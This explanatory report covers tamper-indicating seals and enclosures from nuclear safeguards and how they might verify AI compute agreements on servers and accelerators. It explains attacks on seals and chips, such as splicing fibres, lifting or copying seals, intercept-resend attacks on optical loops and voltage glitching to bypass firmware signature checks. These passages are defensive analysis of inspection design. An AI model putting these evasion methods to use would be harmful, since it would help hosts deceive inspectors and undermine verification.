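# Tamper-indicating seals and enclosures from nuclear safeguards, and their use on AI servers and accelerators

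## What seals and tamper-indicating enclosures do, and why AI servers might need them

A tamper-indicating seal records whether someone has opened the container it closes. A tamper-indicating enclosure also records whether someone has broken through the container's walls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, depends heavily on seals. By its own count, its inspectors verified about 27,900 of them in 2021. More recently, researchers studying how states could verify agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested using seals and enclosures on the computers that train and run large AI models.

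Suppose two rival states agree to limit the training of such models. An inspector from one state visits a data centre in the other, examines a server, closes it, fits a seal and flies home. Six months later, the inspector returns and finds the server in the same place, with the same serial number. The inspector now needs to know whether anyone has opened it since and whether the hardware inside is still the same.

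Nuclear inspectors use seals to maintain continuity of knowledge, which means unbroken grounds for believing that an item is still what it was when someone last verified it. Someone has to verify the item first, because a seal on a box that nobody looked into shows only that the contents have not changed. Sandia National Laboratories, a US laboratory that develops seals and surveillance systems, points out that measuring nuclear material is slow and complicated. Good evidence that nothing has changed saves inspectors from repeating the measurements on every visit.

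### Lock, alarm, tag, seal and enclosure

A lock on the server would slow an intruder down, but finding it closed after six months is weak evidence that nobody got in, since anyone with a key or a pick could have opened it and closed it again. An alarm, which specialists call an intrusion detector, reports entry as it happens. This helps only if someone nearby can respond, and in a rival's data centre the guards work for the rival. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security* distinguishes alarms, which detect intrusion immediately, from seals, which detect tampering after the fact.

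A tag identifies an object. According to *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the simplest tag is a serial number or bar code, though an intrinsic feature of the object can also serve. A good tag lets an inspector confirm that a server is the same one identified earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that basic serial numbers do not hold up against an adversary. A tag alone also does not show whether the server's case has been opened.

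A seal must leave a lasting and unambiguous record of entry, but it need not keep anyone out. For this reason, Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, objects to calling seals "tamper-proof" or even "tamper-resistant". Johnston, who then ran the team at Los Alamos that tested security devices, notes that many seals are easy to break and that the difficulty of repairing them matters more. A seal that nobody could damage would show no evidence of entry. To defeat a seal, an intruder must therefore open it and then restore or replace it so well that the inspector notices nothing.

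Passive seals need no power, and the inspector either reads them on site or takes them away to examine. Active seals contain electronics that monitor the closure continuously or at short intervals and log each opening.

An intact seal on a container's door doesn't show whether someone got in through another side. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three parts of a sealing system: the containment around the material, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself. Inspectors must examine all three. Looking over the walls may be enough for a thick steel container, but a server's case is thin sheet metal with openings for air, so a patient intruder might go in through the back without disturbing the seal. A tamper-indicating enclosure addresses this problem with walls that also show or sense penetration.

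### Evident, resistant, responsive

The terms "tamper-resistant", "tamper-evident" and "tamper-responsive" are often confused. A tamper-resistant object is hard to get into. A tamper-evident one shows that someone got in. A tamper-responsive one acts when it detects the intrusion, typically by erasing secrets. *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses*, a set of IBM lecture slides (Weingart, 1999), gives weight, hard materials and chip coatings as examples of resistance, holographic seals and "bleeding" paint as examples of evidence, and erasure as an example of response. The slides list detection separately, with membranes and sensors for temperature, radiation and voltage, because a device must sense an attack before it can respond to one.

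The US government standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140-3, adds protections in a similar order. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, level 2 requires tamper evidence, level 3 adds a strong enclosure that detects and responds to tampering at its covers and doors, and level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure.

An inspector who returns after six months may discover a break-in to a tamper-evident server up to six months late. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers that delay acceptable where inspectors can reach the hardware and misuse need not be stopped immediately. It expects tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker to build, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. A tamper-responsive server would lose its keys or stop working as soon as someone broke in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees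 for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this version, with an AI chip sharing an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks rules on the chip's use. Tampering wipes the secrets on both and, optionally, blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The proposal, like much of the AI literature, calls the enclosure "tamper-proof", but "tamper-responsive" is the safer term because nobody has shown that such an enclosure would withstand an attack by a state.

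### Why the host is the hardest adversary

Most security hardware protects whoever holds it from other people. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* describes how a service engineer could disable a Visa security module's protective circuits on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks did not worry about this because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits.

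Under an AI agreement, the host of the servers is the party under suspicion, and it also owns the computer room, employs the engineer and keeps the visitors' log. Even honest supervision protects less than it seems to, because the guard who accompanies a maintenance engineer usually does not understand what the engineer is doing, as Anderson remarks in the chapter *Tamper Resistance* of his textbook *Security Engineering*. The same chapter describes an IBM scheme that sorts attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. A state that hosts its own servers has the money of a funded organisation and better access than most insiders.

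The host may also have six months to work on a seal that the inspector spends only an hour with. It can buy identical servers to practise on, since data-centre hardware is sold in large volumes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. The host may have samples of the inspector's devices too. Any box that a rival installs in a data centre could hide equipment for espionage or sabotage, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the designs, and that the host scan the devices and take a random sample of them apart. A seal for this setting therefore has to stay hard to defeat even when the opponent knows exactly how it works.

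Tampering with the seal is only one way a host could cheat. The IAEA lists several ways a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material, and most also apply to AI servers. A host could falsify its records or obstruct the inspector's access. It could borrow equipment from another site during the inspection, as a state might borrow nuclear material, or replace the real item with a dummy. A seal without a good tag offers little protection against a convincing dummy board.

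### From chip to hall

The main part of an AI server is the accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or TPU that does the calculations. It sits beside stacks of fast memory on a circuit board that also holds power circuits and connectors. Several accelerators usually share a tray, the metal drawer that most people mean by "server". The tray also holds ordinary processors (CPUs) that manage the work, network interface controllers that link it to other machines, and a management module with access to readings such as power use. Trays slide into racks, which stand in rows in a data hall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, joins 72 accelerators and cools them with liquid piped to the chips.

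Engineers could draw the boundary of a secure enclosure at any of these levels. The further out the boundary is, the more hardware it encloses and the less data crosses it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that on Nvidia's H100, about 3 terabytes a second pass between the accelerator and its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over the links to neighbouring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes a second over the route towards the wider network. The cabling carries east–west traffic, which runs between machines within the cluster, and north–south traffic, which runs between the cluster and the outside world.

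### Three jobs for a seal

Seals could help show that declared chips stayed in place or stayed switched off. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines a system in which states declare the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. Inspectors choose a random sample of identifiers, the operator produces those chips, and the inspectors check that they are present and unaltered. Video cameras cover the time between visits. Seals would fit easily into this system. IAEA inspectors already use containment and surveillance to "freeze" nuclear material that they have not yet been able to measure, and a seal over a server's power inlet or on a crate of stored accelerators could similarly freeze computing capacity.

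When a seal looks suspicious, inspectors would find it harder to check AI hardware than nuclear material. They can measure what is inside a nuclear container, and the IAEA treats that measurement as the final word. But an accelerator that spent four months on a forbidden training run and then went back into its crate looks the same as one that did not, so counting the chips would not reveal the run. Power records or network logs might, if inspectors have them and can trust them. Otherwise, inspectors would have to rely heavily on the seal.

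Seals also provide no information about chips that the host never declared. This limitation deserves attention because, according to Baker's history, an earlier nuclear safeguards system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

**Protecting the inspector's own equipment.** The nuclear precedent is closest for this job, because the IAEA already uses seals and tamper-indicating enclosures to make sure that nobody has tampered with its instruments. In AI data centres, the equipment to protect might include the network tap proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and capture all traffic in both directions. The proposal does not work out how to physically monitor for secret communication devices. A seal on the tap would not solve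 that problem either, because traffic could leave by an undeclared cable without anyone touching the tap. Baker and colleagues also consider taps on the links between chips, and sensors that record power draw or temperature. They would put these devices in tamper-evident enclosures and have inspectors routinely open a random sample. This looks like the most tractable of the three jobs, because the inspector's side can design the box to be sealed and does not need maximum performance from it.

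**Seals could show that nobody has opened a chip that produces signed statements about its software.** Some AI chips can already sign such statements cryptographically. In principle, an inspector could check the signatures without examining the hardware, but an intruder with physical access may be able to tamper with the chip. In a common attack, the intruder replaces the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software), then disturbs the supply voltage at the instant the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check wrongly passes and the chip runs the intruder's code. As of mid-2025, Nvidia did not claim that its version of the technology could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

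A seal or enclosure would at least show that someone had got close enough to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests adding tamper-evident seals and accelerometers to AI chips at the end of manufacturing. But evidence alone may come too late, because an intruder who extracts the signing key in the first week can forge reports for the rest of the six months, and the inspector will accept them until the next visit. This is the main argument for an enclosure that destroys the key.

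### A spent-fuel cask and a server

A cask of spent reactor fuel is probably the nuclear object best suited to a seal, because it is heavy, stays in place and seldom needs to be opened. According to the IAEA, inspectors can run a seal between the cask and an immovable object so that they don't have to lift the cask to check its underside. They also have more time to detect a diversion of spent fuel than of plutonium metal, because the agency bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to make weapon components. It estimates one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel and seven to ten days for the metal.

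A server has hardly any of these advantages. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so any enclosure around it has to let air or coolant through, along with power and data cables. Technicians open the case to replace failed parts, and each time they do, continuity of knowledge lapses until an inspector verifies the contents again. Baker and colleagues want to oversee the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, and a whole training run of that kind could fit between two visits six months apart.

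The number of seals needed could also be a problem. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors regularly in the field, so its 27,900 seals in 2021 came to roughly a hundred per inspector, across more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The network tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is meant for data centres with on the order of 100,000 accelerators. One seal per accelerator at a single such site would be more than three times the agency's worldwide total for that year. One seal per 72-accelerator rack would reduce the number to about 1,400, but replacing a single failed part could then mean breaking the seal on all 72.

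## Loop seals, from the metal cup to monitored optical fibre

A loop seal consists of a wire or optical fibre and a small body that holds both of its ends. The inspector passes the wire through a closure, such as the hasp on a lid, and locks the ends into the body. To open the lid, an intruder has to cut the wire, pull it out of the body or open the body itself. A good design makes any of this damage hard to repair. The loop seals that nuclear inspectors use range from a metal cup that costs about a dollar to electronic devices that cost a few thousand, though the metal cup takes a surprising amount of work to check.

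### The metal cup seal

The IAEA has used its metal cup seal since 1966. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), the agency adapted it from a US Internal Revenue Service seal. The metal cup seal is about the size of a coin and consists of a metal base and a double copper cap that snaps onto it.

Before a seal leaves the agency's headquarters in Vienna, staff put solder inside it, scratch the surface by hand and photograph the result. The scratches are random, so each seal has its own pattern. On site, the inspector runs a multistranded wire around the item, threads it into the base and snaps the cap shut. The closed cap hides the scratches, so an intruder has to get inside the original to copy the pattern.

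The seal then stays in place for months or years without power or maintenance. A returning inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire, takes the old seal away and fits a new one. In Vienna, staff open the old seal and compare its scratches with the photograph. They also feel the seal and study its appearance for signs of tampering. Heidi Smartt, who works on new seals at Sandia, told Nuclear Engineering International that this part is "relatively subjective".

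One strength of this procedure, for an inspector who distrusts the host, is that the decisive comparison happens in a laboratory the host cannot reach. But the inspector has usually left the site by the time anyone finds a problem. In an AI data centre, a suspicious seal would then require a second trip, and the host would have had extra weeks to remove evidence.

The wire is another weak point, since an intruder might cut it and splice it back together. Sandia describes research on an instrument that would detect such a splice using eddy currents, small electric currents that a changing magnetic field creates in metal. It also mentions a laser method that could confirm a seal's identity from its top surface while the seal is in place.

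A seal becomes less trustworthy with age, even if nobody has touched it. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes regular replacement as good practice because an adversary has longer to plan an attack on a seal that stays in the field. A seal design also becomes less trustworthy the longer it stays in use. The IAEA has used the cup seal for about sixty years, and if someone has found a weakness in it, they can keep exploiting that weakness for as long as the agency uses that type.

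### Passive seals that inspectors can check on site

COBRA is a passive seal that uses a bundle of optical fibres in place of the wire. After closing the loop, the inspector pushes a blade into the bundle, which cuts some of the fibres at random. When light shines through the bundle, the cut fibres carry less of it, and the inspector photographs the resulting pattern of light and dark spots. On the next visit, the inspector takes another photograph and compares the two.

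An intruder who severed the bundle would have to rejoin the fine strands so that they produced the same pattern. Replacing the whole seal would mean reproducing a random set of cuts. Because the pattern forms on site, headquarters does not have to prepare each seal by hand, and the inspector can verify the seal's identity and integrity without removing it.

COBRA costs about a hundred dollars and takes longer to fit than a cup seal. Sandia put the IAEA's use at about 1,200 a year, compared with 18,000 cup seals. Hymel (2014), in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, says the seal works well in most environmental conditions but is sensitive to radiation. Radiation would not be a problem in a data centre, so COBRA may suit servers better than it suits some of the nuclear material it was made for.

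In 2020 the IAEA asked outside companies and researchers to propose ideas for a new passive loop seal. The IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* called in particular for a way to check a seal in the field without breaking it, and for materials that would make tampering more obvious. The agency published about 40 requirements. According to White and colleagues, the seal body had to survive a drop from 1.2 metres and a person stepping on it, and the agency wanted it to last up to three years at temperatures from –50 to +150 °C.

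Replacing such a familiar device was hard for organisational reasons too. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, Enders, Baird and colleagues at the IAEA (2021) explain that the agency had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and that the new seal had to be acceptable for joint use.

The IAEA developed its own solution, the field verifiable passive seal, and first shared the details in 2022. The seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into the surfaces, and inspectors can attach it without tools. The inspector takes three reference photographs using a handheld reader with a special lens and light, and enters the seal's location. The reader sends the photographs and location to headquarters. On a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new pictures with the reference photographs. The reader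 also logs who attached and checked each seal, and when. Staff used to record these details by hand.

The changeover has been slow. The IAEA planned to expand use of the new seal from 2023, and its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) still describes the new seal as gradually replacing the old one. Sandia has meanwhile built a prototype of a different kind of seal, whose body turns black when air gets in.

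Checking a seal on site gives the inspector an answer while they can still act on it. It also moves the comparison from Vienna to the host's premises, so the inspector must keep the reader and the reference pictures away from the host. A seal that can stay in place after a check may stay there for years, which gives an intruder the planning time that White and colleagues warn about. An inspectorate could replace a random share of the seals on each visit and examine the removed seals in the laboratory. This would keep some of the cup seal's protection with much less labour.

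### Electronic seals

Unlike these passive seals, an active fibre seal shows when, between two visits, someone opened the container. It sends light into one end of the loop and checks that the light comes out at the other. If the light stops arriving, a small processor records the time in the seal's memory.

The IAEA's older electronic seal, VACOSS, recorded the date, time and duration of each opening. The agency used it on containers that people had to open periodically, because it could be reattached afterwards. This is valuable for servers, which need regular repairs. A technician could open a server to replace a failed part, and the inspector could later compare the seal's log with the maintenance record. The log would not show what the technician did while the server was open.

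In 1998 the IAEA set out its requirements for the next generation of seals. The loop could be up to 100 metres long, and the seal had to record openings of its own case as well as of the loop. Inspectors would read it over a cable of up to 1,200 metres or by radio from up to 20 metres away. Sandia and Hymel give the following figures for these requirements and for three seals.

| | IAEA requirements, 1998 | VACOSS | EOSS | RMSA |
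|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery life | More than 2 years | 18 months | 3 years | 4–5 years or more |
| Memory | 1,000 events | 10 events | Log that survives a loss of power | 1–8 megabits |
| Protection of messages | Keys of at least 128 bits, preferably a public-key system | Optional encryption | Triple-DES with 128-bit keys | 233-bit ECDSA signatures and 128-bit AES encryption |

A memory of ten events would soon fill up on a server that technicians open every few weeks. The other big change is in how messages are protected, because a log is useful only if the host cannot rewrite it.

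The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) emerged as the successor to VACOSS around 2006. Its case has an inner compartment for the security-critical parts and an outer one for the batteries and connectors, so a technician can service those without touching the rest. EOSS also authenticates its data with triple-DES, an older cipher in which the seal and the inspector's reader use the same secret key. The reader can therefore confirm that a log came from the seal and that nobody has altered it, but anyone who steals the key from the reader can also forge a log.

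Sandia's Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) avoids this problem with a digital signature scheme called ECDSA. Each seal signs its messages with a private key that never needs to leave it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't use that key to forge one. Another advantage for an AI agreement is that the inspector could give the host the public key too. The host might also want to read the messages to check that the seal isn't leaking information about the data centre. The IAEA's 1998 requirements would allow this, since they made authentication compulsory and encryption optional.

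An RMSA seal has a fibre loop of up to 50 metres, a clock, a temperature sensor, tamper sensors and a radio. It sends its messages to a nearby unit called a translator, which stores them and passes them on to a computer, where inspectors can read them on site or from another country. The seal also sends routine reports on its own condition, called state-of-health messages. An intruder who jammed the radio would therefore leave a gap in the reports, whereas jamming a seal that transmitted only when something went wrong could go unnoticed. The inspector could look up the missing entries in the seal's own memory on the next visit.

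How soon the inspector learns of an opening therefore depends as much on the communications link as on the seal. An RMSA seal with a working link could alert the inspector within minutes that someone had opened a server. Without a link, the seal still keeps a detailed record, but the inspector has to visit to read it, just as a cup seal has to be checked in person. A host might well object to a foreign radio transmitter in its data hall, and the parties would have to settle that before choosing a device.

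Electronic seals cost up to a few thousand dollars each. At a site with 100,000 accelerators in 1,400 racks, sealing every rack would cost several million dollars, which is small compared with the price of the racks. Sealing every accelerator would cost a few hundred million dollars, and staff would have to replace the batteries in 100,000 seals.

Failures are also a nuisance at this scale. The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other unattended instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025, counting failures as a share of all uses. Even a failure rate of one in a thousand would leave an inspector with one or two dead seals among 1,400 racks. The inspector would have to decide whether each failure was an accident, and the host would know that a few accidents were normal.

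Electronics also go out of date faster than the things they guard. *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, by Smartt, Brotz and colleagues, examined how the seal would hold up in Germany through reactor operation, spent fuel removal and decommissioning, and identified possible upgrades. The IAEA has since begun to replace EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. By mid-2025 it had installed the new seal at eight facilities in four states and finished designing a wireless version. The word "asymmetric" suggests that this seal uses the public-key approach, which the agency said in 1998 that it preferred. An AI agreement that lasted for decades would need a similar plan for replacing its seals, although the servers themselves would probably need replacing sooner.

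### Two seals in one bolt

On some containers, an ultrasonic sealing bolt both holds down the lid and serves as the seal. The inspector sends pulses of ultrasound into the bolt and records the pattern of echoes, which is different for every bolt. On the next visit, the inspector repeats the measurement and compares the patterns. Sandia describes a version for containers of spent reactor fuel under water, where a paper seal or a delicate wire would be of little use.

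The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has developed this idea for spent fuel in dry storage. Casks may stay sealed for decades, and inspectors receive a radiation dose each time they check or replace a seal. Littmann, Sironi and colleagues (2015) describe a "two seals-in-one" bolt with an ultrasonic identity, an element that shows whether the bolt is still intact, and a channel for an optical fibre. The inspector can connect the fibre to an EOSS or a COBRA seal. After field trials and a vulnerability assessment, inspectors installed the first of these bolts at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania in June 2014.

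The main benefit is that one failure does not end continuity of knowledge. If the EOSS battery runs out, the inspector can still check the bolt's echoes. Without that backup, they might have to measure the contents of a cask again. An intruder must also defeat both seals, and skill at splicing fibres does not help with copying a bolt's echoes.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to AI servers, because inspectors may be unable to reconstruct how they were used. A second seal of a different type is a cheap precaution, as long as a single accident, such as a clumsy repair, would not break both.

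### Copying the light

An ordinary optical seal checks whether the right signal arrives at the detector, but not where the signal came from. The American Physical Society article *Burglar Alarm Based on Quantum Mechanics* describes how an intruder could exploit this. The intruder breaks into the fibre, measures the incoming light and sends an identical copy on towards the detector. Because the detector still receives the right signal, the intruder can open the loop undetected on the other side of the copying equipment. Specialists call this an intercept-resend attack.

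Digital signatures do not protect against this attack. An RMSA seal that receives a good copy of its own light will record the loop as closed and put a valid signature on that record. The signature protects the message after the sensor has produced it, but the attack supplies false input to the sensor before then.

*A tamper-indicating quantum seal* (Williams, Britt and Humble, 2015) describes a seal designed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, to detect the copying. Its light source produces entangled pairs of photons. Measurements of the two photons' polarisation, the direction in which the light vibrates, show a correlation that ordinary light cannot reproduce. The seal sends the photons through optical fibre and checks that the correlation is still there when they arrive. Quantum mechanics prevents an intruder from perfectly copying a photon in an unknown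 state. If the intruder instead measures the photon and sends a substitute, the correlation is destroyed and the seal detects the attack.

The Oak Ridge team concluded from its model and experiments that the seal would detect a substituted signal within ten seconds with a probability above 0.9999. The chance of a false alarm in the same ten seconds was far below one in a billion. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate because a year contains more than 3 million ten-second intervals. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, each seal would raise about three false alarms a year, and 1,400 racks would produce more than 4,000. At one in a billion, all the racks would produce about four.

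In practice, the equipment is hard to obtain and to power. Travis Humble, one of the designers, said in Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* that the seal was approaching the prototype stage and that its light source was the main technical challenge, since "You can't buy those off the shelf." A source and detectors for single photons would also be hard to run for years on a battery. A data centre has plenty of electricity, but it belongs to the host, and Hymel says a seal should be independent of the operator's power supply.

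The quantum seal also protects only the fibre. An intruder might attack the electronics at either end, or cut through the side of the server without touching the loop. For AI hardware, those routes look easier than copying a light signal without interrupting it, so a quantum seal would make sense only after the inspector had dealt with them.

### How many seals, and how many people

Around 2006 the IAEA was using some 30,000 passive seals a year, 2,000 active ones and a few hundred for special applications. More recent counts are a little lower. Wagman, in *Small device, big effect*, reports that the agency verified over 17,000 passive metal seals in 2021, out of about 27,900 seals of all kinds. Many of the rest were probably adhesive paper seals. Sandia put their use at about 12,000 a year, for jobs lasting no more than 24 hours.

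In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals. Its staff carried out 3,136 verifications over 14,302 days in the field, an average of about eight seals per verification and just under two per day. Inspectors also had to measure material, service cameras and check records in those days, so the averages give a fair idea of how much sealing fits into an inspection programme alongside other work.

Cup seals also have to be examined after the inspector returns with them, which Smartt estimates takes about two members of staff. If those two examined 17,000 seals in a year, each would examine nearly 40 per working day, or one every twelve minutes. If an inspectorate put a cup seal on each accelerator at a site with 100,000 of them and collected the seals every six months, it would need about 24 people to examine them at the same pace. With one seal per rack, one person could do it in about four months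 of the year.

These figures leave out the time spent fitting and removing seals, which depends on how often someone needs to open the container. For Sweden's planned spent fuel repository, workers will seal transport casks before shipment and remove the seals on arrival, roughly every day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) says that having inspectors handle every seal would be an onerous burden on the IAEA, and considers letting the state's own operators do it.

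A large data centre would face the same choice. Among tens of thousands of servers, some part will need replacing nearly every day, so an inspector would have to live on site to attend each repair. The host's technicians could reseal the servers instead, but the inspector would then need other evidence of what was inside each server when the technician closed it, such as a camera recording of the repair or a random check of resealed servers.

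### The rest of the container

Every loop seal protects only the closure, so someone could drill through the back of the container and patch the hole without disturbing the seal. An electronic seal would still send a signed message reporting no tampering. Sandia's overview warns that "Containment is as important as the seal that closes it", and adds that containment still does not get enough attention.

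Checking the container walls is difficult partly because the inspectorate rarely chooses the container. Facilities select their own casks, drums and vaults, in so many types that no single method will work for all of them. Data centres would present the same problem, because the host buys servers that manufacturers design for cooling and quick repair.

The IAEA has started to use lasers to check more than the closure. In 2024, its inspectors used a laser mapping system to verify spent-fuel casks in Canada. The agency also has laser curtains, which detect anything that enters a defined area, at five facilities in four states. It describes them as an efficient alternative to sealing each cask separately. Technicians would trigger a curtain all day in a busy data hall, but it could work well around a locked store of accelerators that the host has promised not to use.

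## How an inspector tells a genuine seal from a copy

An inspector who finds a seal that looks intact on a server has to rule out three ways the host could have cheated. The host could have cut off the original seal and fitted a copy, which would look perfect because it was new. It could have opened the original and repaired it. Or it could have moved the original, undamaged, to a substitute server, which specialists call lifting.

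A seal that passes one check can fail another. A lifted seal, for instance, is both genuine and undamaged.

### Patterns that are hard to copy

Sandia's Don Bauder drew up four principles about copying, which Tolk recounts in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a design, as counterfeiters had shown with credit card holograms. People can also duplicate any surface feature, at least down to the level of detail an inspector could check in the field, and any flat pattern, however complicated. The hardest thing to copy is a three-dimensional pattern produced by a random process.

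By this standard, the scratches inside the IAEA's metal cup seal are not especially hard to copy, and their main protection is the cap that hides them.

Sandia's reflective particle tag follows Bauder's last principle. Sandia developed it so that inspectors could count nuclear missiles under arms control treaties. It consists of flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, in a clear adhesive that the inspector applies to the object. When a lamp shines on the tag from one side, the flakes at the right angle show up as bright points in the picture. When the lamp moves, other flakes light up. A photograph of the tag would not work as a copy, because it would show the same bright points wherever the lamp was. A counterfeiter would have to reproduce the positions and angles of thousands of flakes.

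Seal makers can build similar patterns into the seal's own body. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes a COBRA seal with hematite in its casing, and other devices made of swirled plastics or patterned composites. Drilling into such a casing disturbs the pattern, so the same picture can help show both whether the seal is genuine and whether it has been damaged. However, Smartt and Gastelum consider the method impractical for a whole wall or even a large cabinet panel.

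To make a particle tag hard to lift, the adhesive has to grip the surface so firmly that the tag breaks into small pieces when someone peels it. Tolk would prefer a random pattern in the material of the object, which would make transfer virtually impossible, but concedes that this isn't always practical when another party makes the object, as with an AI server.

Specialists disagree about how secure these patterns are. Tolk wrote that nobody had shown a practical way to copy a properly designed particle tag. In a paper reprinted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals*, Johnston says that tags and seals based on complex patterns are often easier to lift or counterfeit than people assume, and that their readers are often easy to fool without copying anything. Johnston doesn't say which tags his team copied. But Tolk worked for the laboratory that invented the particle tag,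 while Johnston's team attacked such devices for a living, so an inspector whose adversary is a state should probably plan for a good copy.

### Comparing two readings

Two pictures of the same tag are never identical, because the camera angle and focus vary slightly and dust settles. Tolk says the reader has to return to within about a millimetre of its earlier position or the reflections change significantly. Software removes the background, lines up the old and new pictures and measures how much they differ, but someone has to decide how much difference to accept.

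Suppose a reader turns each seal's pattern into 100 bits. When inspectors read a genuine seal again, 10 bits differ on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A skilled copy differs from the original by 22 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a bell curve, the choice of threshold has these effects at a site with 1,400 sealed racks:

| Differences allowed | Genuine seals rejected | False alarms per visit | Copies accepted |
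|---|---|---|---|
| 13 bits | 16% | About 220 | 1% |
| 16 bits | 2.3% | About 32 | 7% |
| 19 bits | 0.1% | About 2 | 23% |

A strict threshold catches nearly every copy but produces 220 false alarms. A lenient threshold avoids almost all of these but accepts nearly a quarter of the copies. Engineers often quote the threshold at which the two error rates are equal, here about 4% at 15 bits, but an inspector has no particular reason to choose it. A false alarm may only require another photograph, whereas an accepted copy may never be discovered. This favours a strict threshold, with a second reading for any seal that fails.

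Real fingerprints can be much easier to separate than the ones in this example. *Robust Physical Encryption and Unclonable Object Identification in Classical Optical Networks* (2025) describes an experiment that turned the light spectra of optical chips into strings of bits. Repeated readings of one chip differed in about 10% of the bits, while readings of nominally identical chips differed in 47%. A threshold of 26% would lie about five standard deviations from each average.

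Sandia's reflective particle tags also did well when Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, tested matching software on 4,932 pictures of 244 tags, making about 1.2 million comparisons. On average, the software matched 45% of the features in a new picture to the old one when both showed the same tag under the same lighting, and 0.02% when the pictures should not match.

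The extreme scores were much closer together. The lowest genuine match scored 3.28% and the highest false match 0.46%, so only a threshold between those figures gave no errors. The low genuine scores came from out-of-focus pictures, which an inspector could retake on the spot.

Both experiments compared genuine objects with other genuine objects, so they show that a reader is unlikely to confuse two seals by accident, but not how close a deliberate copy could get. In the invented example, an unrelated seal would differ by about 50 bits and fail at all three thresholds, yet the most lenient threshold accepts 23% of skilled copies. To choose a threshold sensibly, an inspectorate would have to pay specialists to make the best copies they could.

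A damaged tag can also get a high score. Gonzales and colleagues say that their software could not detect a change to a small area of a tag. If an intruder drilled a narrow hole through the tag and filled it, most of the flakes would still match. Tolk found that experienced operators matched prints reliably but could not detect the small variations in a careful counterfeit. Tolk therefore recommends also examining the tag under a hand-held microscope to check the material and look for signs of repair.

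### SecuritySeal and its disappearing key

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a measurable pattern of random manufacturing variation that can serve as an object's fingerprint or as the source of a secret key. For example, circuit delays differ slightly between two chips of the same design. In a good PUF, readings from different devices disagree on about half of the bits, while repeated readings from the same device disagree on almost none. Plaga and Merli (2015), in *A new Definition and Classification of Physical Unclonable Functions*, add that a PUF must resist copying even by an attacker who has had temporary access to the whole device. A host left alone with a seal for six months has this kind of access.

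Sandia's SecuritySeal combines two PUFs, one in a chip on the seal and the other a network of resistors printed on a thin plastic film that sticks to the container. Sandia Lab News' *SecuritySeal* describes the prototype as slightly bigger than a credit card. *Hardware device to physical structure binding and authentication*, a Sandia patent by Hamlet, Stein and Bauer (2013), describes the underlying method.

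When the inspector fits the seal, the chip measures the film and its own circuits. It combines the two resulting strings of bits with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever they differ. The designers chose XOR because one wrong bit in a measurement causes only one wrong bit in the result. The chip uses the result to generate a private key and a matching public key. It sends the public key to the inspector's database, then erases the private key and the measurements. It keeps only "helper data", which lets it correct small measurement errors later.

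On the next visit, the inspector's reader picks a random number, encrypts it with the public key and sends it to the seal as a challenge. The chip measures both PUFs again, corrects the noise and regenerates the private key. It uses the key to decrypt the number and sends it back. The reader checks that the number matches the one it picked, and the chip erases the key again. Recording the exchange doesn't help an intruder, because the reader will pick a different number next time.

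Lifting or sliding the film changes its resistances, so the chip generates a different private key, which cannot decrypt the challenge. An intruder who reads the chip's memory between inspections won't find the old key there. Pressing the film back down should not restore the key, because the resistances would have to return to almost exactly their former values. Moving the film to a new chip also fails, because half of the key's source is in the old chip.

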